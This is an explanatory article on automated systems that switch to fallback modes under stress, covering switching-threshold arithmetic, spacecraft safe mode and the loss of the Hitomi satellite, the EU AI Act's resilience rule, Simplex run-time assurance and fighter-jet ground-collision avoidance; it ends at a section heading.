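# Automated systems that change objectives under stress: designs, trade-offs and failures

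## What it means for a system to change objectives under stress

Many automated systems behave differently when conditions turn bad. A spacecraft with a serious fault stops its scientific work and turns its solar panels towards the Sun. A driverless car that cannot interpret its surroundings pulls over. Engineers design systems this way because the settings that perform best in ordinary conditions often perform poorly in bad ones, and bad conditions are usually too rare to justify running cautiously all the time. The *normal mode* is the system's behaviour in ordinary conditions. The *fallback mode* is its behaviour during disruption, when it gives up performance to protect something more basic, such as the equipment or the safety of people nearby. The *trigger* is the measured condition that makes the system change mode.

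A mobile phone with a battery saver changes objectives when its charge runs low. In normal mode the screen is bright, the processor runs at full speed and apps fetch messages in the background. When the charge reading falls to a trigger level, say 20%, the phone dims the screen, slows the processor and stops the background fetching so that it can still make a call hours later.

The phone can go wrong in two ways. It makes a *false switch* when it changes to the fallback mode although the normal mode would have done better. For example, if its owner is sitting next to a charger, slowing the phone down is a nuisance with no benefit. A *missed switch* happens when the phone stays in normal mode but needs the fallback, as when an ageing battery shows 25% and then dies.

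### What changes when the mode changes

A programmer gave the phone two lists of settings, one for speed and one for endurance, and a rule for choosing between them. Nothing inside the phone represents either goal. Most engineered systems with a fallback mode likewise change their controller, the part that turns measurements into commands, and with it the priorities that the designers built in. The objective itself is in the designers' heads and documents, so saying that a system "changes its objective" is usually shorthand. The phrase covers some changes that go much deeper than others.

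Sometimes a system under stress keeps its objective and changes only its method. *Reference Governor-Based Fault-Tolerant Constrained Control* (2021) simulates an aircraft that loses its vertical stabilizer, the upright fin on the tail. Once an estimator detects the failure, the control scheme steers by differential thrust instead, running the engines on one side harder than those on the other. In 100 simulated runs, the aircraft resumed following its commands within its operating limits.

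A deeper change alters the weights or limits within the goal. *Innovative Gain Reconfiguration for Active Fault-Tolerant Flight Control* (Altunkaya, Catak and colleagues, 2024) deals with faults in actuators, the devices that move an aircraft's control surfaces. After a fault, its method recalculates the gains, which set how strongly the controller reacts to an error, using a function that trades agility against robustness. This worked better than leaving the gains unchanged when the fault was severe and the manoeuvre demanding. Limits can also change while the weights stay the same. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) describes a control layer for computing infrastructure that normally tests each action on a "digital twin", a running simulation of the facility. If the twin goes down, the control layer permits only actions that do not raise power draw, move workloads or alter routing,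 and defers the rest.

A robot that gives up its task has fully changed its objective. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends this when a robot can no longer finish safely, on the grounds that a controlled failure is better than an unsafe outcome. The right fallback depends on what the robot was doing. Freezing on the spot is dangerous for a machine that is balancing, supporting a person or holding something hazardous, so it may need to hold steady, back away, set the load down or hand over to a human.

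The line between these categories is somewhat blurry, because one can always define a single broad objective, such as "keep total cost low over the whole life of the system", and count even the robot's abandoning its task as a method of pursuing it. The distinction still matters in practice. An engineer can judge a new method against the original objective, for example by checking whether the aircraft follows its commands. That test doesn't work when a system abandons its task, so someone has to decide beforehand how much finishing the job is worth compared with stopping safely.

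### Robustness, resilience and the available choices

A system is *robust* if it performs acceptably across a stated range of disturbances without changing its behaviour. It is *resilient* if it can keep or regain essential functions after a disturbance, including one that its designer did not model. *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (Farooq and Zhu, 2026) makes much the same distinction for mobile networks. A base station with two power sources and spare links is robust, because its designers foresaw power cuts and broken cables. Suppose an attacker uses traffic that no filter recognises to flood the local server that an autonomous vehicle depends on. A resilient network detects that the traffic is abnormal, moves the vehicle's service to a neighbouring site and throttles passenger entertainment to free capacity.

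In *System Resilience*, a reference article for systems engineers, Brtis, Cureton and colleagues acknowledge that resilience has many definitions. They favour a broad one, the ability to provide required capability when facing adversity. This definition includes avoiding adversity as well as withstanding it and recovering from it, whereas some practitioners use the term only for what happens after adversity arrives.

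A system can also gain resilience without switching objectives. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (Grover, Zubia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone flying past trees to a target. One path runs close to the trees and works in still air. Another leaves enough room that the drone still arrives if a gust pushes it off course once. The paper measures a strategy by its *breaking point*, the smallest number of disturbances needed to make it fail its specification. It argues for counting disturbances because averaging over gust probabilities hides fragile decisions, while assuming worst-case wind throughout the flight needlessly rules out efficient paths.

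The number of disturbances needed to break a strategy depends on whether it is measured as a worst case or an average. In one small example, a strategy must reach its goal with a probability above 0.4. A single disturbance never breaks it, so its worst-case breaking point is 2. But an adversary who always interferes at one step and only sometimes at another can break it with an average of 1.1 disturbances.

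The drone's designer can make it always optimise (take the short path), always be cautious (take the wide one), or switch, flying close in still air and wide when the wind picks up. Grover and colleagues quote the computer scientist Moshe Vardi: "We must recognize the trade-off between efficiency and resilience." Switching is an attempt to escape that trade-off, or at least to give up efficiency only when conditions require caution.

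How well such a system works depends heavily on what triggers the change. A trigger based on a particular cause, such as one known type of attack, helps only against that cause, while one based on a symptom can also respond to causes that nobody listed. For example, a phone's battery saver responds to low charge, whether the drain comes from a long call, a cold day or a badly written app.

### What a switch is worth

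Whether switching is worthwhile is partly a matter of arithmetic. In an invented example, the normal mode causes losses of 1 unit per hour in calm conditions and 50 in disruption, where the unit could be money or harm on some agreed scale. A cautious mode causes losses of 3 and 10 units per hour in the same conditions. Disruption fills 2% of hours.

| Policy | Cost per calm hour | Cost per disrupted hour | Average per hour |
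|---|---|---|---|
| Always normal | 1 | 50 | 1.98 |
| Always cautious | 3 | 10 | 3.14 |
| Perfect switching | 1 | 10 | 1.18 |
| Switching with 5% false and 20% missed switches | 1.10 | 18 | 1.44 |

The average cost for the normal mode is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 50 = 1.98, and the other rows are calculated the same way. Permanent caution cuts the cost of disruption by four fifths, but it is the worst policy here because it adds 2 to the cost of every calm hour and saves 40 only in the rare disrupted ones. Its average would be lower than the normal mode's only if disruption filled more than about 4.8% of hours.

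Perfect switching needs a perfect detector, so the last row instead assumes a detector that misses 20% of the disrupted hours and switches falsely in 5% of the calm ones. The average rises to 1.44, still well under 1.98. In 1,000 hours, the system spends 16 hours in fallback mode correctly and 49 hours there because of false alarms, which make up three quarters of its fallback time. An operator who sees this could easily conclude that the system is broken and disable it. On these numbers that would be a mistake, since a false switch loses 2 per hour and a missed one loses 40.

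The gain depends on the detector's accuracy. The average is 1.18, plus 1.96 times the false-switch rate, plus 0.80 times the missed-switch rate. Each false switch does less harm than a missed one, but the false-switch rate has the larger multiplier because there are 49 calm hours for every disrupted one. With a false-switch rate of 25% and a missed-switch rate of 40%, the average is 1.99, which is slightly worse than having no fallback.

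The table also leaves out any penalty for changing modes. A phone has almost no such penalty, but a factory line that has to stop and restart has a large one. If each of those 65 fallback hours in 1,000 is a separate episode, a penalty of about 8.3 for each switch into fallback and back cancels the better detector's entire advantage.

Tests can easily miss such costs. *Intermittent Control Is Not Diluted Control* (2026) studies artificial agents that lose and regain the ability to anticipate events, and suggests that the harm from a lapse may depend on how long it lasts, how the agent recovers and how much of its history it retains. Tests that hold the agent in one mode can miss these effects. For the same reason, the four hourly costs in the example would be too low if an engineer had measured each mode separately. Frequent switching can even destabilise a system whose two controllers are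 each stable alone.

### When to switch

We can use the same numbers to calculate how sure a detector should be before it acts. If the chance of disruption in the coming hour is *p*, the fallback saves 40 with probability *p* and loses 2 with probability 1 − *p*. Switching is worthwhile once *p* exceeds 2/42, or about 4.8%. If the switch itself loses another 8, the threshold rises to 10/42, or about 24%. A reasonable trigger may therefore fire when disruption is still unlikely, but it should require a higher probability as the loss from switching grows.

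Farooq and Zhu derive a rule of this kind for a network that is already in trouble. The network can carry on in its degraded state or retreat to a safe mode, which is steadier but provides less service. Let *x* be the distance between the network's state and where it ought to be (the excess length of a queue, for instance). Each step carries a cost for the error, which grows with its square, a cost for the effort of correcting it, and a charge for lost service, s₀ in the degraded mode and s₁ in the safe mode. Switching adds a one-time penalty λ. Compare the lowest achievable cost over two steps with and without the switch, and the answer is to switch when

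g · x² > λ + (s₁ − s₀)

On the left is the expected saving from better control. On the right are the switching penalty and the extra service lost.

The factor *g* comes from working backwards. Take the case where a single number describes the state, and suppose that without correction the error multiplies by a₀ at each step in the degraded mode and by a₁ in the safe mode. At the last step the controller picks a correction *u* to minimise αu² + p(ax + u)², where α is the price of effort and *p* here is the weight on the error that remains. The minimum is αpa²x²/(α + p). Add the weight Q on the error at the start of that step and the result is Π = Q + αpa²/(α + p). This has one value, Π₀, for a network that stays degraded and another, Π₁, for one that has moved to safety. Minimising in the same way over the current step, which still runs in the degraded mode, gives

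g = αa₀² × [Π₀/(α + Π₀) − Π₁/(α + Π₁)]

As an invented example, suppose the error doubles at each step in the degraded mode and halves in the safe mode, with every weight equal to 1. Then Π₀ is 3, Π₁ is 1.125 and *g* is about 0.88. If the penalty and the lost service add up to 3, the network should switch to the safe mode once *x* exceeds 1.84 in either direction. If they add up to 12, the threshold rises to 3.69. The benefit of switching grows with the square of the disturbance while the penalty and lost service stay fixed, so the network should switch only when the disturbance is large. If the safe mode is no better at containing the error, *g* is zero or negative, and no disturbance is large enough to justify a switch that carries any penalty or loses any service.

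The derivation assumes that the controller reads *x* perfectly, that nothing random happens and that the horizon is two steps long. Under these assumptions, false and missed switches cannot occur. Both become possible when the controller works from a noisy estimate, and the threshold must then be adjusted for error rates, as in the hourly example. The formula also implies that a bigger disturbance always strengthens the case for switching, but a real fallback controller can keep the system safe only from a limited set of states, called the *recoverable region*. A trigger that waits for a large enough *x* may fire only after the system has left that region.

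### Getting back to normal

In Farooq and Zhu's model, a system that enters safe mode cannot leave it. Most systems need a way back, but using a single threshold for both switches works poorly. A phone that entered battery saving at 20% and left it at anything above 20% would switch back and forth as the reading fluctuated. Designers usually prevent this with *hysteresis*, which means separate thresholds for the two switches, such as entering at 20% and leaving at 30%. They often add a minimum *dwell time* that the system must spend in one mode before it can switch again.

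*Facultative Swarming* (2026) describes groups of robots in which each region runs either under a central planner or on its own, depending on which is more efficient given resource shortages, threats and disruptions. A congested region can run on its own while the others stay under central control. The proposed switching rule copies the Schmitt trigger, an electronic circuit with two thresholds. The central planner can compute when a region should leave because it still has an overall view of the group. Arranging the region's return is harder because the planner has that view only while the region is under its control.

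*Latching* is stricter, because a latched system stays in its fallback mode until someone resets it, or permanently. A household circuit breaker latches. If a faulty kettle trips it, the current drops to zero only because the breaker has cut the power. The fault remains, so the breaker does not turn the power back on by itself. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends a similar rule for robots, which should resume only after the problem has gone and an authorized person has renewed permission.

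A latch protects against a premature return, but it raises the cost of every false switch. Suppose the earlier detector, with 5% false and 20% missed switches, now holds the system in fallback mode for a full day after each switch, until a technician resets it. If each hour's conditions are independent, the system spends about 62% of its time in that mode. The average cost rises from 1.44 to about 2.46 per hour, which is worse than having no fallback. Cutting false switches to 1% of calm hours lowers it only to 2.02. A latch therefore needs either a far more selective trigger or a much quicker technician.

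### What European law asks for

In the European Commission's online text, *Article 15* of the European Union's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. It allows robustness to be achieved through technical redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". A fail-safe plan is therefore one permitted way to meet the requirement for resilience. Engineers try to distinguish robustness from resilience, but the Act does not. The article also does not specify when a system should switch to a fallback, what rate of false or missed switches is tolerable, or how the system should return to normal operation.

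The Act's preamble is slightly more concrete. *Recital 75*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when certain anomalies appear. This suits a system that can stop safely, but it is less helpful for a robot that is physically supporting a person.

None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Article 15 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU product laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by those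 dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out by then. The rest were still in development. For now, designers have no harmonised standard for what counts as an adequate fail-safe plan under Article 15.

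## Spacecraft safe mode and the loss of the Hitomi satellite

Spacecraft safe mode is probably the clearest case of an automated system changing its objective. In normal mode, a spacecraft points its instruments, collects data and fires its engines according to a timetable. After a serious fault, it does only what it needs to survive until people on Earth can help. *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft* (Pujari, Imken and Lightsey, 2019) defines safe mode as a state in which non-essential equipment is off and the spacecraft holds an orientation that keeps it charged, at a stable temperature and able to receive commands.

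The switch to safe mode has to be automatic because controllers on Earth can't respond quickly. A radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, and controllers may be in contact with a spacecraft only every few days. If its solar panels turn away from the Sun, its battery can run flat long before the next contact.

### Entering and leaving safe mode

The software that triggers safe mode compares measurements with limits. These measurements include battery charge, temperatures, the angle between the solar panels and the Sun, and the time since the last command from Earth. For a small fault, the software may switch to a spare part. It triggers safe mode when the spare does not solve the problem or the fault threatens the whole spacecraft.

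The steps for entering safe mode vary between spacecraft. The Japan Aerospace Exploration Agency's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) describes them for Hitomi, an X-ray observatory in Earth orbit. In the version of safe mode that used thrusters, the satellite would first switch to its backup sensors, control processor and thrusters. If it was turning faster than 0.08 degrees per second, the thrusters would slow it down. It would then search for the Sun, rotating about each of its three axes in turn if necessary. Finally, it would point its solar panels at the Sun and spin slowly to save propellant until commands arrived from the ground.

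Safe mode normally latches, as a circuit breaker does, because the absence of further faults may mean only that the suspect equipment is off. The software can detect that a limit has been crossed but usually cannot identify the cause, and a spacecraft that left safe mode by itself could repeat the same failure with less charge in its battery. Controllers therefore download its records, look for what went wrong and restart the equipment in stages.

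The drawback of safe mode is the time recovery takes. Pujari and colleagues count an outage from the fault until normal operations resume, which includes the wait for the next contact, the investigation and the time commands take to reach the spacecraft. For a proposed Mars orbiter, they assume one four-hour contact every three days, so more than a day would typically pass before anyone on Earth knew about the fault.

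### How often missions enter safe mode

The best statistics come from a database of 240 safe-mode entries that Travis Imken and colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory compiled. It covers 21 interplanetary spacecraft, beginning with Galileo, launched in 1989. Pujari and colleagues fitted curves to these records and found that entries were 245 days apart on average and that recovery took an average of 56 hours. At those rates, a spacecraft enters safe mode about three times every two years and spends roughly 1% of its time in it.

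The gaps vary a lot. On the fitted curve, the chance that the next entry comes within *t* days of the last one is

1 − exp[−(t/228)^0.867]

This gives an 80% chance of another entry within 400 days, and half of all gaps are shorter than about 150 days. Because the exponent is below 1, the risk of another entry is highest just after the last one and then declines. This may be because spacecraft with unsolved problems keep returning to safe mode. But the curve pools all 21 spacecraft, and a mixture of reliable and unreliable ones would produce the same pattern even if the risk for each were constant. Recovery times fit best as two groups. About 95% average two days, and the other 5% cluster around nine days.

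Mission planners care more about unusually bad outcomes than average ones. Pujari and colleagues simulated a six-year Mars mission a million times with each of three statistical models. At the 99.7th percentile, safe mode took up slightly less than 4% of the mission, or a little over 80 days.

### BepiColombo's shortened burn

Safe mode recently succeeded on BepiColombo, a joint European and Japanese mission to Mercury. On 3 September 2026, BepiColombo separated from the module that had propelled it across the inner solar system. The remaining spacecraft entered safe mode, adjusted its orientation, reconfigured itself and then reported to Earth, according to the European Space Agency's *BepiColombo begins Mercury arrival with MTM separation success* (2026).

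It entered safe mode again on 21 November, at a much more delicate moment. Four thrusters had begun a planned 37-minute burn to put it into orbit around Mercury (Emily B, 2026, *BepiColumbo Orbits Mercury Despite Curtailed Insertion Burn*). The burn stopped after achieving 77% of the planned change in velocity. When contact resumed after a scheduled gap, controllers found the spacecraft in safe mode. ESA's *Latest updates* (2026) attributes the early stop to a software glitch but doesn't specify whether safe mode ended the burn or began afterwards.

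About five and a half hours after the burn started, the flight dynamics team confirmed that Mercury had captured the spacecraft. It was circling the planet every 75 hours instead of the intended 58. Controllers adjusted the later burns without adding any, and the mission's two science orbiters remained on schedule to separate on 9–10 December.

### How Hitomi broke apart

JAXA launched Hitomi on 17 February 2016 to study black holes, galaxy clusters and other X-ray sources. The satellite broke up on 26 March. It had cost $273 million, according to Scientific American's *What Killed Japan's Hitomi X-Ray Satellite?* JAXA reconstructed the failure from telemetry, simulations and telescope observations. The times below are in Japan Standard Time.

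Hitomi tracked its orientation with two kinds of instrument. A gyroscope unit measured how fast the satellite was turning, with a small, steady error. A star tracker measured where the satellite was pointing, more slowly but without this error. Software compared the two measurements to estimate the gyroscope error and subtract it.

The satellite was due to finish turning towards a new target at 03:22, while the Earth was blocking the star tracker's view. After the view cleared, the tracker locked on to some stars at about 04:10, and the software restarted its estimate of the gyroscope error. The designers had made this estimate react strongly after a restart so that observations could begin sooner. It therefore jumped to a high value, which further star readings would normally have soon brought down. But the tracker lost its lock almost at once, probably because a default setting that engineers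 had yet to adjust left it with too few bright stars to work with. The estimate stayed at 21.7 degrees per hour.

The satellite was not turning, but its software now calculated that it was. To cancel this imaginary rotation, the software changed the speed of the reaction wheels, which turn a satellite by spinning faster or slower. This made the satellite actually rotate, at about 22 degrees per hour.

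The star tracker was working again by 04:14, and its readings were correct. But to filter out noise, the software discarded any reading that differed from its own estimate of the spacecraft's orientation by more than 1 degree. At 21.7 degrees per hour, the estimate and the readings drift that far apart in less than three minutes. The tracker had been out for slightly longer than that, so from then on the software rejected the readings that could have corrected its estimate.

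A Sun sensor could also have exposed the problem as the solar panels turned away from the Sun. The designers had left it out of the safe-mode trigger because it measured accurately over only 20 degrees. Normal observing allowed the satellite to point up to 30 degrees from the Sun line, so they worried that the sensor would interrupt observations unnecessarily. The trigger instead used the software's own estimate of orientation, so it relied on the same calculation that had gone wrong. The designers had also considered an automatic check for missing star-tracker updates, but they left that job to ground staff and did not explain the procedure adequately.

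Data from three passes over ground stations in Spain and Australia, starting at 05:49, showed signs of trouble, including low power. Controllers had planned only distance measurements for these passes, and nobody intervened.

Hitomi failed to switch to safe mode for almost six hours because of an effort to avoid false switches. If the panels had started out facing the Sun directly, a working trigger set at 30 degrees would have fired in about an hour and a half. According to JAXA's analysis, the satellite would then have entered a gentler safe mode, which used the wheels instead of the thrusters, and would have reset the faulty estimate.

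Instead the wheels kept accumulating momentum. Magnetic coils normally slow such wheels by pushing against the Earth's magnetic field, but the software was operating the coils based on the wrong orientation. At the last contact, which ended at 10:04, the wheels' momentum was 112 newton-metre-seconds. Minutes later it passed the limit of 120, which triggered the thruster version of safe mode.

The thrusters made the rotation worse. To decide how long to fire each one, the software multiplied the turning force it needed by a table of numbers, and six of the 24 numbers in the table had the wrong sign. JAXA illustrates the effect with simplified figures. Suppose that the software needs to turn the satellite in the negative direction about one axis, which should mean firing thrusters 2 and 4 for 100 seconds each. With the wrong signs, the firing times for the four thrusters come out as

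(0, −100, 0, −100)

The next step in the calculation was there to save fuel. It subtracted the smallest of the four times from all of them, which gives

(100, 0, 100, 0)

Thrusters 1 and 3 fired and turned the satellite in the positive direction, so every attempt to brake a positive spin made it faster. In about half an hour, Hitomi's spin rate rose from less than a hundredth of a degree per second to a speed that tore off its solar panels and a long extendable arm carrying X-ray detectors. JAXA calculated that the panels would snap at about 150 degrees per second and the arm at 90 to 125, depending on the axis. JAXA stopped trying to recover the satellite on 28 April.

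### How the error stayed hidden

The faulty table had been on board since 28 February. Extending the arm had changed the distribution of the satellite's mass, so the thrusters needed new settings. An operator at a support company copied numbers from one software tool into another that required positive values, but did not convert the negative ones. The operator was doing this task for the first time and had no manual. A spoken request to a colleague to run a simulation did not make clear that the new values needed checking, and JAXA ordered the upload without confirming that anyone had checked them.

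The mistake in Hitomi's thruster settings went unnoticed for four weeks because the satellite used its wheels for ordinary pointing. A similar mistake in the wheel settings would probably have shown up at the next manoeuvre. Daily operation tests a system's normal mode, but a fallback can go unused for months and then has to work when something else has already failed. Unlike Hitomi's thruster settings, which were wrong, a pacemaker's emergency settings can harm some patients even when they are exactly as designed.

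Even a small chance of a hidden error can make a fallback worthless. In the earlier hourly example, switching to the fallback cut the loss in a disrupted hour from 50 to 10. If a faulty fallback led to a loss of 1,000 instead, a chance of a fault of about 4% would cancel the whole reduction of 40, because a fault adds 990 to the loss and 0.04 × 990 is about 40.

NASA's Mars Global Surveyor was lost in a similar way to Hitomi. It entered safe mode in November 2006 with the wrong orientation to the Sun and overheated its batteries, according to doc.surf's encyclopedia article *safe mode in spacecraft*. NASA's investigators traced the failure to a computer error five months earlier.

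JAXA prescribed several checks for its other missions. Controllers should normally send a spacecraft only settings that engineers verified before launch, and should test any others on a simulator first. Such a test would very likely have saved Hitomi, because JAXA's simulation with the faulty table reproduced the runaway spin. Software should not reject star-tracker data for long periods, and when that data is unavailable, the safe-mode trigger should use independent measurements such as Sun-sensor readings or solar-panel power. JAXA also made independent checking of software mandatory and separated the jobs of project manager and chief scientist. Hitomi's project manager had also been responsible for scientific results, and the requirements for its control system covered observing conditions in detail but contained little about safety.

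The agency also ordered a detailed review of the operating plans for its BepiColombo orbiter, whose critical operations would begin eight years after launch. ESA's *Training while flying* (2026) describes how European and Japanese teams rehearsed the arrival at Mercury together, including one exercise in which an anomaly forced them to abort and reschedule a simulated separation. The rehearsals did not prevent the glitch in November, but they presumably helped the controllers deal with it.

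### When stopping is dangerous

Safe mode is often criticised for assuming that waiting is safe. It usually is when a spacecraft is cruising between planets, but one that stops its engine while entering orbit may fly past its target. *Statistical Analysis of the Role of Invariant Manifolds on Robust Trajectories* (2024) warns that safe mode, by switching off all thrusters, can cause a mission to fail completely if it interrupts a manoeuvre that must happen at a particular point. In December 1998 NASA's NEAR probe entered safe mode during its first attempt to orbit the asteroid Eros, tumbled out of control and was nearly lost permanently, according to doc.surf.

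The objection is valid at these moments. In the hourly example, switching was worthwhile when the chance of disruption exceeded 4.8%. If a false switch ruins a manoeuvre that cannot be repeated, and so loses 400 instead of 2, that threshold rises to 400/440, or about 91%.

Controllers can suppress safe mode for a short critical period. They disable some triggers and change the response to others, for example by having the spacecraft switch to a spare computer and carry on with its timetable. NASA's New Horizons probe entered safe mode ten days before its July 2015 flyby of Pluto, when there was still time to recover. For the flyby itself, controllers set it to correct faults and rejoin its planned sequence without waiting for help.

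Suppressing safe mode also removes protection against real faults, so it makes sense only while stopping is more dangerous than continuing. Hitomi's designers had weakened its safe-mode triggers for routine operation, when an unnecessary entry into safe mode would have meant losing some observing time, which is much less serious than missing a planet.

Mission planners can also choose a route on which an interruption does little harm. BepiColombo approached Mercury unusually slowly, with 16 burns planned, so later burns could make up for a short one. The plan had this tolerance partly because it was designed to save fuel. According to Tangermann (2026), in *Distant Spacecraft Near Mercury Hit by Outage Like All Those Banks*, flight dynamics manager Frank Budnik explained that the spacecraft would not have had enough propellant to do the job in fewer burns.

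Planning for interruptions is harder for spacecraft with electric engines, which push gently for months at a time. *Initial Guess Generation for Low-Thrust Trajectory Design with Robustness to Missed-Thrust-Events* (2025) uses the Jet Propulsion Laboratory statistics to decide which outages a route must allow for. Checking every pattern of outages would take too much computation, so the method considers at most three outages. For 98 days of continuous thrust, the paper estimates that considering a single outage covers about 90% of the possible cases.

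*Robust Halo Orbit Stationkeeping Under Missed Thrust Events and Maneuver Execution Errors* (2026) models a spacecraft that needs regular small corrections to stay in orbit and switches at random between full control and none. The user supplies a time F, within which a failure has a 90% chance of occurring, and a time R, within which recovery has a 95% chance of occurring. The model assumes that the risk of failure and the chance of recovery stay constant over time, so the average time to failure is F/ln 10 and the average outage is R/ln 20.

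That assumption conflicts with the declining risk in the safe-mode records, but the error is fairly small. Pujari and colleagues' fitted curves put F at about 596 days and R at about 8. With those values, the model would predict an average of 259 days to failure and 2.7 days to recovery, compared with 245 and 2.3 on the fitted curves. Carrying spare propellant to make up for thrust missed during such outages leaves a spacecraft with less mass available for everything else.

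## A safety monitor that takes over from another controller

In *run-time assurance*, a monitor checks a system while it runs and overrides the main controller when that controller's commands would lead to harm. The main controller may be a conventional program, a neural network or a human pilot. A spacecraft in safe mode can often wait days for help, but the fallback on an aircraft diving towards the ground must act within seconds. It must then return control to the main controller, since a jet can't stay in an emergency climb while engineers look for the cause.

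### The Simplex architecture

Many of these monitors follow the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in the 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, calls Simplex a technique for combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

For example, suppose a programmer has a fast new sorting program that may contain mistakes and a slow old one that someone has proved correct. The computer runs the fast program, checks that the result is in order and has all the original items, and runs the slow program if the check fails. The final list is always correct, and nobody has to prove anything about the fast program.

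A Simplex system for controlling a machine has three parts, which *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes for a vehicle following a path. A high-performance controller does the normal work but has no guarantees. A high-assurance controller keeps the machine stable and safe, though it may perform less well. A decision module switches to the high-assurance controller when the high-performance controller's actions may be unsafe, and switches back once the machine is safe and stable. Designers usually add hysteresis or a minimum dwell time to stop the two controllers from alternating too quickly.

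Engineers need to verify only the high-assurance controller and the decision module, which is much easier than verifying the whole system. This is partly because, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out, the high-assurance controller only has to maintain or recover safety. For example, a program that can only stop a car could be the fallback for one that can drive it across a city.

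A monitor greatly reduces verification work in aviation, where rules for commercial aircraft require the most serious failures to be "extremely improbable", or about one in a billion per flight hour. Showing this by testing alone would take a fleet of 1,000 aircraft more than a century of continuous flight. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) note in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that a monitor gets no harder to verify as the main controller becomes more complex, and that engineers need not verify it again each time they change that controller. They add that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

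### When the monitor has to act

The decision module has to predict trouble, not just check whether the system is within its limits now, because a crash cannot be undone the way a computer can sort a list again. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

The recoverable region excludes such states. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines it as a set of permitted states that the system will not leave if the fallback controller takes over anywhere within it. The region therefore depends on both the fallback controller and the machine, so a car with better brakes has a larger recoverable region.

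Consider a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its fallback is to brake at 5 m/s², and the brakes take effect 0.5 seconds after the monitor acts. If *v* is the speed, *t* the delay and *a* the braking rate, the car needs a distance of

vt + v²/2a = 20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 m

A monitor that takes over 45 m from the obstacle acts too late. The car covers 10 m before the brakes take effect and cannot stop in the remaining 35 m, so it hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s. This is a missed switch even though the monitor eventually acted. Taking over at 90 m is a false switch, because the main controller could have carried on safely for another two seconds.

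The best setting is slightly more than 50 m because the monitor's information is never perfect. If the distance sensor can be wrong by 2 m, the setting needs another 2 m. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car can travel 2 m between checks, which raises the total to 54 m. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a general version of the correction for time between checks, in which designers multiply that time by the fastest rate at which the state can change and shrink the recoverable region by the result.

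A late trigger also avoids interrupting careful drivers. A driver who brakes gently, at 3 m/s², to stop 5 m short of the obstacle starts braking about 72 m away. A monitor set at 90 m would interrupt this driver every time, while one that recalculates the necessary distance as the car slows, with the same allowances for error, would never interrupt.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 fighter lost consciousness above the Arizona desert while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed the student three times to recover. During the third call, the jet rolled upright by itself and pulled out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground, as Hobbs and colleagues recount.

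The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow through a recovery and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers, lists the inputs as navigation data, the aircraft's performance and the stored terrain. When the predicted path leaves almost no room above the ground, the system takes over from the pilot, rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot doesn't need to do anything, but can override it.

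*Point of Recovery*, an article by Shapiro in Air Force magazine, lists the system's three requirements in order of priority. The first is to do no harm, for example by never making the aircraft go out of control. The second is not to interfere with low flying, mock combat or close formation. The third is to prevent collisions.

That order makes sense even though a missed switch can kill the pilot and a false one only spoils an exercise. A system that seized the controls during low flying could itself be dangerous, and pilots would soon learn to override it. Waiting also does little harm. In the earlier hourly example, every disrupted hour in normal mode did damage, but a dive does none until the aircraft reaches the ground. As long as recovery is still possible, waiting gives the pilot a chance to pull up unaided and makes it clearer whether they will.

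Once the aircraft is on a safe path, Auto GCAS returns control to the pilot. It does not need to stay engaged until it is reset, as a spacecraft's safe mode does, because software can easily check whether the aircraft is clear of the ground. But the pilot may not be ready to take over. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) puts the average blackout at 12 seconds, followed by 15 seconds of recovery. The monitor keeps running and can act again, although handing control to a surprised human is also a problem in airliners.

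Hitomi's operators never tested the satellite's faulty thruster settings before its fallback used them. By contrast, the Air Force Research Laboratory's test programme, which ended in 2010, included 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to Shapiro. The Air Force had a working version by the early 1990s but halted the programme because of misleading accident data. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the earlier analysis had not compared accidents with hours flown. His own review concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because the pilot reacted too slowly or was incapacitated. The system entered service on F-16s in 2014.

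The US Navy tested a similar system for the Marine Corps's older F/A-18 Hornets between 2023 and 2025. It gives visual and audible warnings first and takes over only if the pilot doesn't respond. NAVAIR's *Test squadrons prove ATAWS ready for legacy Hornet pilots* (2025) reports 64 test flights, including 16 to check for false warnings and recoveries over desert and mountains. The testers found only minor anomalies, and the jets behaved as the simulator had predicted. The Navy's newer Super Hornets will start getting Auto GCAS itself, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

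### How many aircraft it has saved

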